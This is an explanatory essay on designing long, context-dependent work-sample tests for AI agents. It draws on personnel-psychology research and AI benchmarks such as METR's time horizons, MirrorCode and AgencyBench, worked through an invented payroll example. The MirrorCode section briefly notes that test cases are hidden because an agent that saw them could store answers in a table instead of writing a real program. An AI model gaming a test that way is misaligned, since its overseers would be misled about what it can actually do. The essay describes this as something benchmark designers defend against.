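# Designing long work-sample tests for AI that depend on job context and learning

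## What a work-sample test is and what long jobs add to it

In a work-sample test, a candidate does a piece of a job and an assessor grades the result. For example, an applicant might type a letter for a typing job or repair a gearbox for a maintenance job. Personnel psychologists have studied these tests for decades as a way to choose employees, and people now evaluate AI systems similarly, by giving them a program to fix or data to analyse and grading the result. Most work-sample tests use tasks that fit into a day, but much paid work takes longer. An assignment may run for weeks, depend on things that only someone inside the firm knows, and go better the longer a person has worked on it.

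A hypothetical firm with 1,200 employees has one programmer who looks after its payroll-data software. The software reads hours from the time clocks, applies the firm's rules on overtime and leave, and writes the file the bank uses to pay everyone. The firm wants to know whether an AI system could do her job, so it has to decide what to test.

### Signs and samples

The firm could test general ability with logic puzzles or a programming quiz, or it could give the candidate a copy of the payroll software with a real fault to repair. Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, traces this distinction to the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell, who drew it in 1968. In their terms, a quiz score is a sign of some disposition, from which the employer must infer how the candidate would work, while the repair is a sample of the behaviour the employer wants to predict. Wernimont and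 Campbell held that past behaviour is the best guide to future behaviour, so they would first look through an applicant's earlier work for examples of what the job requires, and set a work sample only if they found none.

*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) gives a working definition of a work-sample test: applicants perform selected tasks that resemble those of the job physically, psychologically or both; every applicant follows the same procedure; and experts in the occupation help set the scoring.

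The obvious reason a sample should predict better than a sign is that it leaves less to infer, but Smith passes on several others from the earlier literature. A complex task may call on abilities that interact, which adding up scores from separate tests would miss. It also brings out work habits. And it may favour people who have done the job before, which is weak evidence of aptitude. This matters for AI too, because a system that met the same code in its training data would have a similar head start.

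A test that resembles the job does not always predict performance on it. Among the studies in Smith's review, Campion (1972) had maintenance mechanics in a food company install pulleys, repair a gearbox, align a motor and fit a bushing. Their scores correlated with their supervisors' ratings on all three scales he used, while none of the paper-and-pencil tests did so significantly. Inskeep (1971) tried the same approach with sewing-machine operators, using tasks almost identical to parts of their work, and found almost no correlation with their piece-rate earnings (−.02, −.06 and −.08). Smith suspects that piece-rate earnings were a poor measure of how good the operators were. If so, the problem was the earnings measure rather than the test, and a designer could not detect it from the test scores alone.

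### Testing people who do not know the job yet

An ordinary work-sample test is for candidates who can already do the work. So QIC-WD's *Work Sample Tests* (2020), a research summary for child-welfare employers, advises against testing anything that new staff will learn in training or on the job. If the payroll firm followed that advice, it would leave much of what makes its programmer valuable untested.

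Robertson and Downs described the exception, the trainability test, in a 1979 review that Smith summarises. It has three steps:

1. An instructor teaches the applicant a task, using standard instructions and a demonstration, and the applicant may ask questions.
2. The applicant performs the task unaided.
3. The instructor records the performance and rates how well the applicant is likely to do in training.

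Robertson and Downs collected 24 correlations from 16 studies, most of which compared test scores with later success in training. Twenty were statistically significant, and ten exceeded .50. They also found that the tests were expensive and so specific to one job that employers had to redesign and revalidate them whenever the job changed. A year later, Robertson and Mindel tried trainability tests in six craft trades. Scores correlated significantly with performance after three weeks of training in only three of those trades.

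The closest precedent for a test of long work is probably the one Reilly and Manese built for telephone switching repairmen in 1979. The full training course lasted six months and cost about $25,000 per person. Their test was a miniature version of the course that took 40 to 60 hours, and they found that people who finished it quickly tended to finish the full course quickly too.

Siegel and Bergman (1975) took 99 US Navy recruits who had failed the written entry test for machinist's mates, taught them parts of the job in sessions of 15 to 30 minutes, and tested what they had learned. Nine months later, these scores predicted five of seven measures of job performance better than the Navy's written tests did. At 18 months, the written tests predicted six of the seven measures and the training scores predicted none. Only 54 of the recruits were available at nine months and 34 at 18, and critics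 objected to the statistics, but Siegel found a similar, smaller decline in the training scores' predictive power in a larger study in 1983. Siegel and Bergman's explanation was that the lessons captured specific skills, which get a person started, while continued success depends on more general abilities. A test of what an AI system learns in half an hour may therefore sample the wrong kind of learning for a job that goes on for months.

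Adding a lesson does not always improve a test. In *Trainability Assessments and Work Samples*, Pajo (1987) randomly assigned 89 first-year typing students to a plain work sample or a trainability test. Both predicted the students' later grades, but the best single predictor was the number of errors on the plain work sample. Pajo thought this might be because the tutors were inexperienced with trainability tests. A trainability test also measures only the level an applicant reaches after the lesson, so someone who could already do the task looks just as trainable as someone who learned it in the lesson.

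### How well work samples predict

Psychologists measure how well such predictions work with a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between people's test scores and a measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. A coefficient of 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship with performance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. With a coefficient of .33, people who score one standard deviation above average on the test perform, on average, a third of a standard deviation above average at work.

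For years the standard validity figure for work samples was .54. It was the highest value in a table of 19 selection methods in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), just above the .51 for tests of general mental ability. Schmidt and Hunter had taken it from *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984). Roth and colleagues then went back to the underlying studies and arrived at .33. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a re-analysis that appeared in a journal in 2022, also gives .33, but it took the figure from Roth and colleagues, so it is not a second confirmation.

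Schmidt and Hunter estimate that the standard deviation of the yearly value of workers' output in the same job is at least 40% of salary, or at least $16,000 for a job that pays $40,000. If an employer hires people who score on average one standard deviation above the applicant pool, each hire is worth 0.54 × $16,000 = $8,640 more a year than a random hire on the old estimate, and 0.33 × $16,000 = $5,280 more on the new one.

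The main argument of Sackett and colleagues, which concerns range restriction, does not explain the drop for work samples. An employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the people it has hired. If they all scored well, the narrow spread of scores makes the correlation look weaker than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues showed that earlier reviewers had taken large adjustments from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of existing employees, where the restriction is usually slight. This error explains much of the drop for general mental ability, from .51 to .31. But Schmidt and Hunter had no means of making this adjustment to the .54 for work samples, as they state in a note to their table.

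For work samples, the data changed. According to Roth and colleagues, the influential early review by Asher and Sciarrino counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some of its studies had dropped the middle third of scorers and compared only the top with the bottom, which inflates a correlation. In others, the person who rated job performance had also given the test or knew the scores, and six such coefficients averaged .69. After Roth and colleagues removed these cases, the average raw correlation was .26. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, and an unreliable performance measure hides part of any real relationship. To correct for this, Roth and colleagues divided the correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, which they put at .60 for ratings and .80 for objective measures. The result was .33. Hunter and Hunter left no list of the studies they used, so it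 is impossible to tell how much each flaw contributed to the older number.

Of the 54 studies behind the new figure, 53 tested people already in the job, so the evidence that work samples identify good applicants, rather than good employees, is weaker than either number suggests. Work samples still hold up fairly well against the alternatives. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranks structured interviews first at .42 and job knowledge tests second at .40, and presents the ranking as support for samples over signs. Figures like these describe differences among people, and none of them carries over to AI systems.

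### Agents, harnesses and time horizons

The candidate in an AI work sample is an agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by opening files, running programs and reading the output. Software called the harness supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions. The test score measures the model and harness together. If the payroll firm tests a model in a harness that keeps notes between sessions and then deploys it in one that does not, it has deployed a different candidate from the one it tested.

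The commonest way to express how long a task an agent can manage comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the human time of tasks that an agent completes half the time. Human time is how long the task takes a person with the relevant expertise, which METR establishes mostly by timing people. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones. One way of writing such a curve is

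p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time of the task, h the 50% time horizon, and k a number for how steeply success falls off.

Suppose, with invented figures, that h is four hours and k is 0.87. The agent then succeeds on 92% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 49 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in their data, roughly a factor of five. The four-hour horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and it does not mean that the firm can rely on the agent for every job a person finishes in a morning.

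Human time also doesn't measure difficulty in the everyday sense. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the host points out that for people who can solve a simple differential equation, doing so may take no longer than multiplying two two-digit numbers, although far fewer people can do it. Rein, a METR researcher, agrees and says METR wants to factor out expertise. He notes that models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions but still struggled with tasks only slightly harder than booking a flight. Task length was meant to capture this weakness, which the hard questions missed.

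### Four properties of long work

"Long" work usually has several other properties. These can occur separately, as some small invented tasks from the payroll firm show, but people tend to treat them as one.

A job can take a person weeks just because it repeats a short task many times. A clerk who copies 9,000 paper timesheets into a spreadsheet, at half a minute each, needs two working weeks. The instructions fit on a page, every cell has one correct value, and the clerk needs to know no more for the last timesheet than for the first.

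Job context is knowledge of one workplace's code, history, conventions, people and preferences. For example, when the depot's clock file arrives late, the programmer has to ring one of two people called Jensen, and only one is the right person to call. An incumbent, someone who already does the job and has its context, knows at once which one. A newcomer, who has the right profession but not the context, can only guess, although one sentence would be enough to tell them.

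A task requires learning when the candidate has to discover something while doing it and then use that discovery. For example, a tester could invent a record format with a hidden rule, and a program that accepts or rejects each record the candidate submits. After 20 minutes of trial and error, the candidate must sort ten new records into valid and invalid. The incumbent has no advantage because the format is new, and a program can mark the answers.

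An open-ended result has many acceptable forms and no answer key. One example is a four-sentence notice telling staff that payday is moving from Friday to Thursday. All the facts are in the request, and the job takes ten minutes. Two good notices may share hardly a phrase, and a notice may contain every fact and still be bad.

The programmer's real assignments combine all four. If the firm adopts a new overtime rule, she might need three days to build it in, while an outside contractor would need three weeks. Calling this a three-week task would be misleading, because most of the contractor's time would go on learning how the firm does things. Kwa and colleagues report the same effect with METR's own software, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. If an agent failed the overtime job, the reason would be just as unclear. More documentation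 would help if the agent had never known about the Jensens, but not if it had lost track of the work on day two, repeated an error that the first test run had already exposed, or written a good solution that the grader did not recognise.

### Why most AI tests keep context low

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their 170 tasks required much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project. They wanted separate units of work that a person could reliably finish within a time limit, using the instructions provided. In one of the longer tasks, the candidate has to speed up a program that simulates financial trades, aiming to make it thirty times faster without losing any of its functions. This takes a person about eight hours, and it makes no difference which firm the program came from.

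Such a task is practical because anybody with the starting files and a few paragraphs of instructions can run it again on next year's agents. A test made from the payroll firm's software would also need the firm's old tickets and unwritten rules, and would then represent only that firm. Employers faced the same choice long ago. Pajo, drawing on Downs, attributes the long neglect of work samples partly to cost, since each job needed its own test, while written tests were available ready-made.

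Tasks that need little context are also fair to outsiders. METR can hire a competent stranger, give that person the same information as the agent, and treat the time they take as a property of the task. If success depended on knowing the Jensens, both would fail for a reason unrelated to skill.

It also allows automatic grading. Rein says that METR favours software work partly because code can check the result, which is hard to arrange for a summary or a piece of fiction. Even in software, automatic grading is less reliable when the right choice depends on context. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer who uses her knowledge of the organisation's priorities to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. In the payroll firm, the patch may be right on the day before payday and wrong a week later. A scoring program that checks only whether the fault has gone would pass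 either fix.

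## Choosing the job and linking its tasks

The payroll firm has only one job to test, but its programmer does far more in a year than any test could cover. The firm decides it can prepare and grade twelve tasks. Both the tasks it picks and the way it links them can change the result.

### From a list of duties to twelve tasks

The firm begins by listing what the programmer does. Her support tickets, calendar and sent mail are better sources than her job description, which nobody has updated since she joined. Someone should also sit beside her through one full pay run, since she has probably stopped noticing some of what she does. Each duty on the list should be narrow enough that a candidate could do it well and the next one badly. Joe Kwon, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho drew up such a list of more than 60 tasks for frontier AI research. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter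 of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, economists' existing tools are too imprecise to show how close AI is to automating that work.

Success can differ widely within one job. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These are the company's estimates of its own work, but if they are right, a tester who sampled only monitoring would report a success rate about three times that of one who sampled only serving code.

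Next, the firm weights each duty by multiplying its share of hours by a score for the harm a bad result would cause. The score runs from 1 (somebody is annoyed) to 3 (staff are paid late or the wrong amount). The firm includes harm because mistakes in a duty that takes little time can still do a lot of damage. All the figures here are invented.

| Duty | Share of hours | Cost of a bad result | Hours × cost | Tasks in the test |
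|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay runs and their input files | 30% | 3 | 90 | 5 |
| New rules on overtime and leave | 20% | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Faults that staff or the bank report | 20% | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| Updates to the software and its database | 10% | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Questions from staff and managers | 15% | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Planning changes with HR and finance | 5% | 3 | 15 | left out |

Leaving out planning, the products add up to 225, so pay runs get 90/225 of the twelve tasks, or 4.8, which the firm rounds to five. Weighting by hours alone would have given pay runs four tasks, and questions two instead of one. The cost scale is also a judgement, and scoring costs as 1, 3 and 9 would have given pay runs six tasks and questions none. Recomputing the final score with a second set of weights is a useful check on whether the decision would change.

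Weights can also decide which of two agents comes out ahead. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six kinds of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 56.5% overall and Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Opus 47.7%. Claude scored higher on research, by 68.8% to 64.4%, but lower on code generation, by 24.0% to 50.7%. Newer models have replaced both, but an employer who wanted a researcher and went by the overall score would have picked the agent that scored lower on research.

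The firm then has to draw actual tasks from each duty. It should pick a random stretch of several weeks from last year's tickets, take the tickets in their original order, and fill any gaps in the duties from the weeks on either side. The stretch should be random because a programmer picking the tasks may choose the interesting ones. Drawing individual tickets at random would also avoid this problem, but it would break the links between tasks. If there were 400 tickets and each relied on one particular earlier ticket, twelve tickets drawn at random would contain an average of 12 × 11/399 such links, or about a third of one link. The drawback of using a single stretch is that it may be unusual, since December, for example, has year-end work that May lacks.

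A representative sample can also be too easy. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. The firm could add a task or two that it expects every current agent to fail, and report their results separately so they don't distort the weights.

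Last, the firm records what it left out. It left out planning changes with HR and finance because that duty has no answer key and the people involved would disagree about what a good plan is. The record should give the duty's share of hours and of weight, why the firm left it out, and whether its absence probably raises or lowers the score.

Kwa and colleagues published a record of this kind with their time-horizon study, and Witkin quotes from it in *Against the METR graph*. Automatic scoring made the study's tasks less open-ended and reduced the need for value judgements. None of the tasks involved working with or against other agents, and few required the candidate to use a scarce resource sparingly. Witkin argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. The record alone doesn't support so harsh a conclusion, but readers can debate it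 only because the researchers published the record.

Leaving out hard-to-grade work seems to make the agent's score too high, though the evidence covers only two kinds of task, both from METR's later attempt to include more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The firm should therefore write "score probably too high" beside planning.

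### One long project

Once the firm has chosen the tasks, it has to decide how to connect them, which matters most when something goes wrong early. It could merge them into a single project with one result at the end, require the candidate to pass each task to reach the next, or run them as a series of separate tasks in one workplace.

In a single project, the candidate can fix an early mistake at any time before handing in the work, as people do. If it never notices the mistake, all the later work that depends on it may be wrong, and the tester can't tell from the final score where the error began. There is also no natural point to reset the workspace, because a reset would replace the candidate's work with the tester's.

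Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, a benchmark of such projects. METR published early results on 10 April 2026, and Epoch AI launched the full benchmark in June. The agent can run a program on any input and see the output, but it cannot read the code. It also has documentation and example tests. Without internet access, it must write a new program that produces exactly the same output. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, ranging from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools.

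Each program comes with hundreds to thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides 34% of them on average, because an agent that saw them all could store the right answers in a table instead of writing a real program. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, so it has a good chance of catching its early errors. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. An estimate this wide supports little more than the claim that agents can do some work that takes people weeks. For the most complex programs, Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need months. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

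MirrorCode does not count gotree as solved, because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rare case in a command for date annotations. Whether such a failure matters depends on the job. A biologist might never encounter that case, but one wrong line in a bank file could mean someone is paid the wrong wages.

At the June launch, Claude Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper's finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. This figure is higher because a program counts towards the 17 if any attempt by any model succeeded. Agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and an email-authentication library. The paper estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored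 about 30%.

The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on some that had signs of it. It concludes that memorisation doesn't dominate the results, though it may still contribute.

This work is long but needs almost no job context. The original program, its documentation and the examples form a precise specification, and whatever the original does is correct by definition, including its bugs. The agent never has to find out who uses the program or what they would prefer. If the payroll firm asked a newcomer to copy its software this way, the job might take months, but the newcomer could finish without learning job context such as the fact that there are two people called Jensen.

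People disagree about what else the length represents. A reader's comment under Epoch AI's announcement describes the targets as collections of standalone functions, each straightforward to write, which would make the project a set of short jobs. Epoch AI would presumably answer that the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program, since it has no source code to translate piece by piece. Clark, a co-founder of the company that makes Claude, thinks the results show that agents can figure out an unfamiliar system from its inputs and outputs alone. A designer could test the reader's objection by giving the agent the list of functions at the start. If the success rate hardly changed, working out the structure would not have been the hard part.

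### Ladders and streams

A ladder suits skills that build on each other, and the Continual Learning Exam, a benchmark of learning across tasks, uses ladders. An early failure ends the run. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of twelve tasks. If it may attempt all of them, it passes 10.8 on average. On a ladder, the expected number is

0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹² ≈ 6.5

and the agent reaches the top only 28% of the time. The agent and the tasks are the same in both cases. The tester also learns nothing about the tasks above the failure, so a single badly written task near the bottom can hide most of what the agent is able to do. Resetting the workspace and letting the agent continue would fix this, but then the test is no longer a ladder.

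In a stream, the candidate moves on to the next task whether or not it passed the last one, and it keeps the same files, colleagues and history. Each task has its own score. If the candidate fails an early task, it also fails any later tasks that depend on that task's output, but it can still pass the rest. This is closer to ordinary employment, where someone who makes a mistake in February's pay run still has to do March's.

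AgencyBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, falls between a ladder and a stream. Its 138 tasks are grouped into 32 scenarios of one to five tasks each, and the agent receives the tasks within a scenario in order of increasing difficulty. In one scenario, the agent builds a browser version of the board game Gomoku, adding features in each of five tasks. On average, a scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

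An agent passes a task by meeting at least 60% of its criteria. If it falls short, another AI model plays the user, tells it which criteria it missed and why, and lets it try again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The agent can therefore repair its worst early failures before moving on. Even after passing, though, it may start the next task with up to 40% of the last task's criteria unmet.

The feedback is also more generous than most workplaces would provide, because few managers check each draft against the full marking sheet and say what is missing. The explanations themselves do seem sound. Human experts rated the simulated user's explanations 4.69 out of 5 for consistency with explanations other experts had written, which is good evidence of this.

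Li and colleagues write that the results of earlier tasks influence later ones, and that each task has an isolated workspace to prevent interference. Both can be true only if some of the earlier work is passed on, such as through a copy of the files or the conversation record. Anyone who builds an ordered test should write down exactly what passes from one task to the next. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the agent lost something or never received it.

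### The twelve payroll tasks

The payroll firm chooses a stream because it wants a score for each duty and the programmer's real work arrives that way. In this invented test, the twelve tasks take an incumbent 60 hours and a newcomer 90, which gives a context ratio of 1.5. The ratio was five for the outside contractor, who needed three weeks for an overtime rule that would take an incumbent three days. The newcomer's ratio is lower because they get a written handover, which the contractor lacked, and can spread the effort of learning the workplace over twelve tasks.

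In task 1, the candidate completes an ordinary pay run and finds out which Jensen to ring about the depot's clock file. In task 2, it investigates why depot staff appear to arrive an hour early all summer, and discovers that the depot's clock never changes to summer time. In task 3, it writes a program that compares two pay runs and lists unusual differences. Six of the nine later tasks show how the links work:

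| Later task | What it needs from earlier tasks | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Complete a pay run when the depot's file is late | Which Jensen to ring (task 1) | Fact |
| 6. Build in a rule that pays extra for work after 8 p.m. | The depot's clock is an hour slow in summer (task 2) | Fact |
| 7. Complete the first pay run under the new rule | The overtime code (task 6) | Artefact |
| 8. Move the software to a new version of its database | The comparison program (task 3) | Artefact |
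| 9. Correct the overtime for shifts that cross midnight | The overtime code (task 6), and practice at tracing one person's hours through the system (task 2) | Artefact and skill |
| 12. Complete the December pay run | The corrected overtime code (task 9) | Artefact |

An artefact here is anything the candidate made, such as a file or a program. A task stands alone if the designer cannot fill in the middle column for it. A few such tasks are fine, but they should not count as evidence about linked work.

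### Testing whether the links are real

Tasks can follow a set order without depending on each other. In the Gomoku scenario, a strong agent might rewrite the whole game each time and lose little. To check whether a later task depends on an earlier one, the tester removes the item in the middle column, changes nothing else, and reruns the later task.

To remove a fact, the tester must delete it from the agent's notes and from every file that mentions it. An artefact is easier to remove because the tester can simply delete it. A skill cannot be deleted, so the tester gives the later task to a fresh copy of the agent that has all the right files but has not done the earlier task.

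Suppose the firm runs task 6 twenty times with the fact about the depot's clock and twenty times without it. The agent succeeds 14 times with the fact and 5 times without. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 17 to 73, so the link is real, though its strength is uncertain. For task 8, the agent succeeds 14 times with the comparison program and 12 times without. A difference of 10 points from so few runs could easily be chance. But if the agent took twice as long without the program because it had to write another one, the link is real and affects time. The tester should therefore compare time and spending as well as success.

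An agent may do worse simply because something it expected is missing, so it helps to run a control in which the tester deletes an irrelevant file of similar size.

If removing the item doesn't change success on the later task, the cause is usually a leak, such as a code comment that mentions the slow clock, or an item that the agent can rediscover in a minute. The tester can close a leak, but if the agent rediscovers the item easily or never needed it, the link should come out of the table. If success falls to zero without the item, the later task's score largely repeats the earlier one's, and twelve tasks provide much less than twelve tasks' worth of information. In the most useful links, losing the item makes the later task harder but not impossible.

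### When to reset the workspace

When tasks depend on each other, one failure can cause others, so the firm needs a rule for when to restore the workspace to a correct state. Suppose an agent gets the overtime code wrong in task 6 but would otherwise do everything right. Without a reset, it also fails the pay run in task 7 and tasks 9 and 12, which all build on that code, so it passes 8 of 12 tasks, or 67%. If the tester installs correct overtime code right after task 6, the agent passes 11, or 92%. The lower score measures how the agent performs when nobody checks its work, while the higher one measures how well it does each task from a correct starting point.

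A sensible rule for a stream is to reset when someone would have noticed the error in a real job. The bank would reject a badly formed file the same day, so the tester corrects it at once. Staff would complain about wrong overtime when their payslips arrived, so the tester leaves that error in place through task 7 and corrects it before task 8. The agent then passes 10 of the 12 tasks, or 83%. The tester leaves untidy code alone if nobody would look at it.

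After a reset, the correct code may reveal a fact that the agent failed to discover, and the agent's notes will still describe its own code. The tester should announce the change as a colleague would, in a short message saying what changed. The tester should also score each task before any reset, keep a log, and apply the same rule to the people whose hours are used to set the human time.

If the budget allows, the tester can copy the workspace after a failure and run the remaining tasks twice, once from the faulty state and once from the correct one. In the overtime example, this shows that the mistake in task 6 caused three later tasks to fail.

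## Giving the system the context an employee would have

The payroll firm now has twelve linked tasks, but it still has to decide what the candidate will know on the first morning. The firm's programmer can draw on eleven years in the job for every ticket. A candidate that starts with no context would spend much of the test guessing, but if the firm gave it every fact the tasks require, it would only have to follow instructions.

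AI researchers often use "context" to mean the text a model is working from at a given moment, which is different from job context. A model's "context window" is the most text it can take in at once. The two meanings are easy to confuse because people usually give an agent job context by putting text into its context window.

### Five kinds of job context

Job context comes in several kinds, and some are much harder to collect than others. The examples from the payroll firm are invented.

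| Kind | Example | Where a tester can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Written records | The union agreement on overtime | Shared folders, manuals, the code |
| Working history | Two years ago the programmer began rounding clock times to the quarter-hour, then stopped after complaints | Old tickets, mail and earlier versions of the code |
| Unwritten conventions | Nobody changes the overtime code in the two days before a pay run | Watching people work |
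| People's preferences | The finance manager wants pay differences sorted by department | Her replies to past reports |
| Who knows what | Only one of the two Jensens understands the depot's clock file | Asking staff, or reading chat logs |

To find out what the twelve tasks require, the firm can go through the original tickets with the programmer and note each time she relies on something the ticket doesn't contain. Suppose she does so 40 times, and a colleague finds 26 of those facts somewhere in the firm's records. A candidate with every document the firm owns would still lack the other 14. The number of missing facts is probably higher, since she won't mention those she no longer notices herself using.

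### Naur's argument that documents are not enough

A list of facts can only contain what someone can put into words. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the most important part of a programmer's knowledge cannot be put into words. He said programmers build up a theory of their program, meaning an understanding that lets them explain how it relates to the world outside, justify why each part is as it is, and see how best to change it when somebody wants something new. He saw the code and documentation as by-products, and thought the theory could not be rebuilt from them alone.

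One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A second group of programmers set out to extend it, with full documentation, annotated code and advice from the group that had written it. In several major cases they proposed patches that would have ruined its simple structure, even though that structure already offered a better solution, which the documentation discussed at length. The original group saw the problem immediately. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the original group's guidance, and years of additions made the structure useless.

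If Naur is right, a candidate with all the documents is still at a disadvantage to the incumbent, so a failure may reflect a missing theory rather than a lack of skill. The disadvantage should be largest on tasks that change the software, such as adding a new overtime rule, and smaller on routine pay runs. A patch can produce correct pay and still damage the code, which a scoring program could miss, so someone who has the theory needs to read the patch. Naur also thought newcomers acquire a theory by working closely with people who already have it, so a test that supplies only documents would leave out the main way of learning the job.

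Naur's evidence was two cases from industry, both about human readers. An agent can read eleven years of tickets in an afternoon, which no new employee would do, and it may recover more from them than he expected. The firm can test whether its own documents are enough. It gives several newcomers the documents and several others the documents plus a day with the programmer, then has both groups add the same overtime rule. If the programmer finds no difference between the groups in their code or the time they took, the documents were enough for that task.

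### Outsiders and maintainers at METR

The context ratio measures how much job context is worth on a particular task:

context ratio = newcomer's time / incumbent's time

Both people must do the same task to the same standard. A ratio of 1 means that knowing the workplace saves no time.

The range of 5 to 18 that Kwa and colleagues report for METR's own software comes from a very small experiment. They took five recent issues from an internal code repository and split one in two, which made six tasks. Only four of these have a time for both a maintainer and an outside contractor. Maintainers scored the contractors' solutions as they would a colleague's, from 0 for one that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could accept as it was.

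| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Context ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of the divided issue (the contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

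The lowest ratio is probably too low, because the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could use it. The longest task, which took a maintainer almost four hours, has no contractor time, so all four ratios come from jobs of 20 minutes or less. On jobs that short, an hour spent learning the code exceeds the time spent on everything else. On a three-week job, the same hour would barely change the ratio, although a longer job may also require more context. The table is good evidence that the effect can be large, but the firm shouldn't use its ratios as estimates.

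The ratio also does not isolate job context, because some contractors lacked professional knowledge that another contractor might have had. They did not know the tools the code relied on, and one question that came up was "what is DVC?", a program for managing data. The AI models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. In about 30 attempts, none of the three models, all from 2024, managed to add the comments that took a maintainer five minutes.

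Overall, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a time horizon may therefore correspond to the work of a person with little context. This matters to anyone who uses a horizon to make forecasts about employees. Measured in contractors' time, an agent with an 81-minute horizon has an even chance of fixing the plotting step, which takes a maintainer five minutes.

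Context also affected the grading. Different maintainers' scores for the same solutions correlated at 88 to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50 to 60%. The test will therefore need the payroll firm's programmer as a grader, even if outsiders could do the tasks.

### Whether to keep context out

Keeping context low has practical advantages, and Kwa and colleagues argue that it also makes the human times more accurate. The people who set those times know much less about the work than an employee would, so their times on ordinary company tasks would overstate how long an employee needs.

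In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale objects that leaving context out of the tasks removes what METR should be measuring. Most software development happens in messy environments that people have had time to get used to, which probably gives them an advantage over AI. To predict when AI will automate programming jobs, METR should compare it with programmers who know the code. On this view, METR should have added context to the tasks and hired people who were familiar with it.

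Kwa and colleagues have a partial answer. They chose to forecast a one-month horizon partly because new employees begin to finish their induction around then, so an agent that can manage a month of work might be able to acquire context as an employee does. This is plausible, but tasks that need little context cannot confirm it, because an agent could excel at long, self-contained projects and still never think to ask for missing context, such as which of several people named Jensen to call.

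Which side is right depends on what the test is for. METR wants to compare models over many years, but the payroll firm wants to fill one job, so it has little reason to remove the parts that are hard for outsiders because they lack context. The firm can give the system that context in four ways, and each tests something different.

### Documents at the start

The easiest way to give the system this context is to hand it a folder of manuals, rules and old tickets. This tests whether it can find the relevant passage and apply it. However, when Kwa and colleagues told agents about a local file that explained how to use a programming interface, the agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error.

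How much the instructions should contain is a separate choice. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested shorter prompts on *GDPval*, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI that experts grade by comparing a model's work with a professional's. The shorter prompts averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to look in the attached files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them, and it struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

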